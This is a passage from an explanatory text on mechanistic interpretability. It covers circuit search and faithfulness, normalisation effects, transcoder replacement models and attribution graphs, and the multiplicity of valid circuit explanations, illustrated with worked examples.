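Finding such a circuit is easier than it sounds because there are so many possible combinations of nodes. If a model had 10,000 nodes, there would be about 2²⁹¹ ways to keep 30 of them. The stories task used ten names, and there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign one of two answers to each. These counts don't prove that a suitable circuit exists. But in earlier experiments on vision tasks, researchers found subsets of randomly weighted networks that performed well, so choosing which components to keep can achieve much of what training normally does.

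The nodes kept by the search sometimes behaved differently once the rest were removed. In one pronoun circuit, the only attention head attended equally to every word, although in the full model it attended mainly to the name. The circuit could still pick out the name because the values it kept were large on names and nearly zero elsewhere. The circuit therefore left out the step that the original head uses to find the name.

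Some changes of role are less serious than they look. One node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit. This could happen if the node receives 1 from one component on every name and −1 from another on female names. Its activation in the full model is then 1 for male names and 0 for female names. If the circuit omits the first component, these become 0 and −1, and the difference between the genders is preserved. Such a shift can't explain other cases. In the circuit, one node's activation at the end of the sentence indicated the gender of the first name, but in the full model its activation there didn't depend on that name.

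Researchers can detect changes of this kind by running the full model and the circuit on the same sentences and comparing the activations of each kept node. They can also run the search on a nonsense task to see how large a circuit the method needs when there is nothing to find. Here the circuit for the real task needed about a third as many nodes as the one for the nonsense task, which is some evidence that it used structure already in the model.

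The replication set discarded nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas the original work used averages. With averages, the pronoun circuits had around 100 nodes and may have matched the model better. The results are therefore evidence against choosing circuits by size and task performance alone, but provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is useful.

### How normalisation amplifies a weak signal

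Part of the mismatch comes from the same rescaling of the running sum that accounts for some self-repair. Deleting most of the nodes shrinks the sum and the divisor used to rescale it far more than removing one head does, so the rescaling greatly amplifies whatever is left.

Suppose 20 components each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the right answer, and everything else in the sum adds up to 10 in a perpendicular direction. The signal is 2, and the whole sum has size √(2² + 10²) ≈ 10.2. A circuit might keep one of the 20 components and a perpendicular remainder of only 0.1.

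| | Signal | Size of the sum | Signal after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2 | 10.2 | 0.20 |
| Circuit | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Circuit with the full model's divisor | 0.1 | 10.2 | 0.01 |

The circuit has a twentieth of the original signal but ends up with more than three times as much after division. It performs well because the other components are missing, so its performance doesn't show that this one component accounts for the original answer.

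In the replication, holding the divisors at the full model's values made the circuits much larger for the same loss. It also improved the circuits' answers on same-gender sentences for the model described above, but it made those answers worse for a smaller model, which surprised the researcher. Fixing the divisors prevents only one of the ways to construct a circuit.

### Replacement models and their error terms

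Another way to simplify a network is to replace its blocks of neurons with parts that are easier to interpret. A transcoder is a separately trained network that takes a block's input and predicts its output using a few active features. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that layer and every later one. Replacing all the blocks with transcoders gives a replacement model.

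The prediction is never perfect, so researchers usually add an error term for each layer and word position, equal to the true output minus the predicted one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the resulting local replacement model, which also fixes the attention patterns and the divisors at their values on one prompt. This model reproduces the original exactly on that prompt, however good or bad the transcoders are. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to the input.

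The network y = h + d from the beginning shows why. Suppose a transcoder reproduces h for positive x but misses d, which becomes active when x exceeds 2. At x = 3, the original network outputs 4 and the transcoder outputs 3, so the error term is 1.

| | Output at x = 3 | Output at x = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 4 | 0.4 |
| Transcoder alone | 3 | 0.4 |
| Transcoder plus the error term from x = 3 | 4 | 1.4 |

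The error term corrects the answer at x = 3 but makes it wrong at x = 0.4, where the transcoder alone was right. It records how much the transcoder missed but not what the missing computation was.

Researchers use the local replacement model to draw an attribution graph for the prompt. The graph's nodes are the input words, the active features, the error terms and the output. Each arrow shows the direct effect of one node on another, which is what the source writes multiplied by the rate at which the target responds to it. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't show why a head attends where it does, and it can't be used to predict the result of an edit that would change where the original model attends.

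Researchers then prune the graph to make it small enough to read. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps at most the 7,500 most influential features, because the others are considered unlikely to be important, and drops weak nodes and arrows from the displayed graph. Like the thousand small contributions described earlier, the dropped effects could matter together. This kind of pruning gives less opportunity to construct a circuit, because it ranks nodes by influence instead of searching for the subset with the lowest loss. For this reason, the researcher who ran the nonsense task expected attribution graphs to better match the models they describe, but had not tested this.

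Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than error nodes, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input words to the output that travels along paths without error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a completeness score of 0.90 and a replacement score of 0.62 for its best transcoder, averaged over 100 prompts. The replacement score can be much lower because small gaps add up along a path. If 10% of the influence at each step came from error nodes, only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% would get through five steps without passing one. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports higher scores for transcoders of GPT-2 and a small Llama model, with completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8.

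Neither score measures what happens when the error terms are removed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore distinguishes reconstructing a layer's output from replacing the whole model. In its tests, transcoders reconstructed the output better than one simplification that kept the model's own neurons and worse than another. But when the whole model was replaced, the transcoders' output probabilities were substantially further from the original's than those of any neuron-based version. Small errors in one layer change the input to the next, and *DifFRACT* (2026) warns that in an image generator these errors can build up into a visibly different picture.

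Similar problems affect circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews a study in which circuits small enough to interpret had a faithfulness of only 0.21, and removing the error terms from the running sum severely disrupted the model.

### Explanations that skip a step

A replacement model can also match every output and still misrepresent the computation. In 2026, researchers demonstrated this with a network they had built by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. The first layer has four neurons,

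e₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1),  e₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 1),
e₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄ − 1),  e₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃ − 1),

and the second layer has one:

t = ReLU(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ − 1).

If both pairs differ, exactly two of the first-layer neurons are 1 and t is 1. Otherwise t is 0.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table, and four of these each recognised one of the four inputs for which t is 1. In this explanation, t is computed directly from the inputs, but the network computes it in two steps, which separate transcoders for each layer recovered correctly.

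On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e₁ and e₃ are both 1. If we intervene on the original by setting e₁ to 0, t falls to 0. In the cross-layer explanation, t stays at 1 because it doesn't depend on e₁. The lookup table is therefore sound for all 16 inputs but not for interventions on the first layer's results. Whether this matters depends on the explanation's purpose. The lookup table would mislead anyone trying to find out whether a model works through intermediate steps or has memorised its answers.

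The training objective encourages the shortcut because it penalises active features, but letting an already active feature write to more layers increases the penalty only slightly. In one common version, the penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors joined into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers then has a total length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have lengths adding up to 4.

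There is indirect evidence of the same tendency in language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the output came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, but with per-layer transcoders the influence was spread fairly evenly across layers.

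The two methods also gave different accounts of how Gemma continues a standard software licence, where the word "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The cross-layer graph suggested pure memorisation. The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering the model against these features changed "sell" to "selling". The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, so they aren't specific to the licence. This supports the per-layer account, but nobody knows the true computation. The researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer graph could be right here and that the intermediate step could be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

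### How many circuits fit one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of one behaviour in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned exclusive-or. They tested every combination of its neurons and connections and found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy on slightly noisy inputs.

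They then tried to label each circuit's neurons with logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations at every step. The average circuit had 535.8 valid sets of labels. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could represent their variables. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

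Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search left out circuits that kept most of the network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after about four gates.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Joining any of these to the unpruned earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many. Most large networks can't be searched this way, and the count for a language model is unknown.

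Accuracy counts only the final 0 or 1, so a stricter test may easily tell some of these circuits apart. In 2026, researchers tested two equally accurate circuits from another small exclusive-or network. The circuits' raw scores differed, but tests on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range did not clearly show which circuit was closer to the network. The researchers then changed internal values and compared the effects.

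| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Give a kept neuron another normal value | One circuit followed the network somewhat more closely |
| Give a kept neuron an extreme value | Most circuits passed |
| Give a discarded neuron another normal value | Little effect on the network, so both circuits passed |
| Give a discarded neuron an extreme value | The network's output changed, so every circuit failed |

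Only the first test helped distinguish the two circuits. Extreme values probably pushed the tanh neurons to the flat ends of their range, where different circuits behave alike. The last test is also uninformative, since almost any discarded neuron with a path to the output can change the output if set to a large enough value. The researchers preferred the circuit that did better in the first test but considered the gap too small to be decisive.

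### Circuits that change with the data

Two circuits can look very different and still give the same answer on every input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether language models copy rare and common words in different ways. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by following "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The researchers sorted words into four groups by how often they occurred in the models' training data and added a mixed group. They ran ACDC three times for each group in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

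The circuits for different groups had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. These differences alone do not show that the models have a special mechanism for rare words. Even repeated searches with words from the same group gave different circuits, and connections found only with one group also helped with the others. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Researchers could also swap activations between rare and common words without disrupting the copying.

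To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six models that used different components for copying and recall, the tests found differences in both the circuits' connections and their behaviour. This makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing, although it doesn't rule out very small differences or differences at particular word positions.

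The way a circuit is run can hide these patterns. Keeping every outgoing connection from a selected component, rather than only those ACDC chose, can raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Many of the differences between circuits then disappear because the test has restored the missing connections.

In the pronoun experiment, circuits that reached the same loss gave opposite answers on new sentences. In the copying experiment, circuits with different connections gave much the same answers across all the word groups. Testing each circuit on inputs that weren't used to find it distinguishes these two cases, but comparing circuit diagrams doesn't.

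### When more than one explanation is sound

If two explanations are both sound for a set of queries, no query in that set can distinguish them. In the exclusive-or network introduced at the start, the circuit with only v₁ and the circuit with v₂ and v₄ are both sound for ordinary inputs.

| Query | Network | v₁ alone | v₂ and v₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output on any input | x₂ | x₂ | x₂ |
| Output with v₁ flipped | Opposite of x₂ | Opposite of x₂ | x₂, because v₁ is absent |
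| Output with v₂ flipped | Opposite of x₂ | x₂, because v₂ is absent | Opposite of x₂ |

Each circuit correctly predicts the effect of flipping its own nodes. Deleting either circuit from the network also makes the output 0 on every input, so both pass the usual tests of whether a circuit is sufficient and necessary. We could say that the network reads x₂ from v₁ while the other nodes cancel, or that it combines v₂ and v₄ while v₁, v₃ and v₅ cancel. We already know everything about this network, so no new measurement could show that one description is the real mechanism.

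One could adopt a convention of choosing the smaller circuit. Méloux and colleagues doubt that size is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation, and in their experiments this rule still left more than one circuit. They suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that are based on different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

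If the query set also includes flips of any single node, both circuits fail, because flipping v₃ changes the network's output and neither circuit contains v₃. A sound explanation for those queries has to keep all five nodes from v₁ to v₅, including the ones that cancel.
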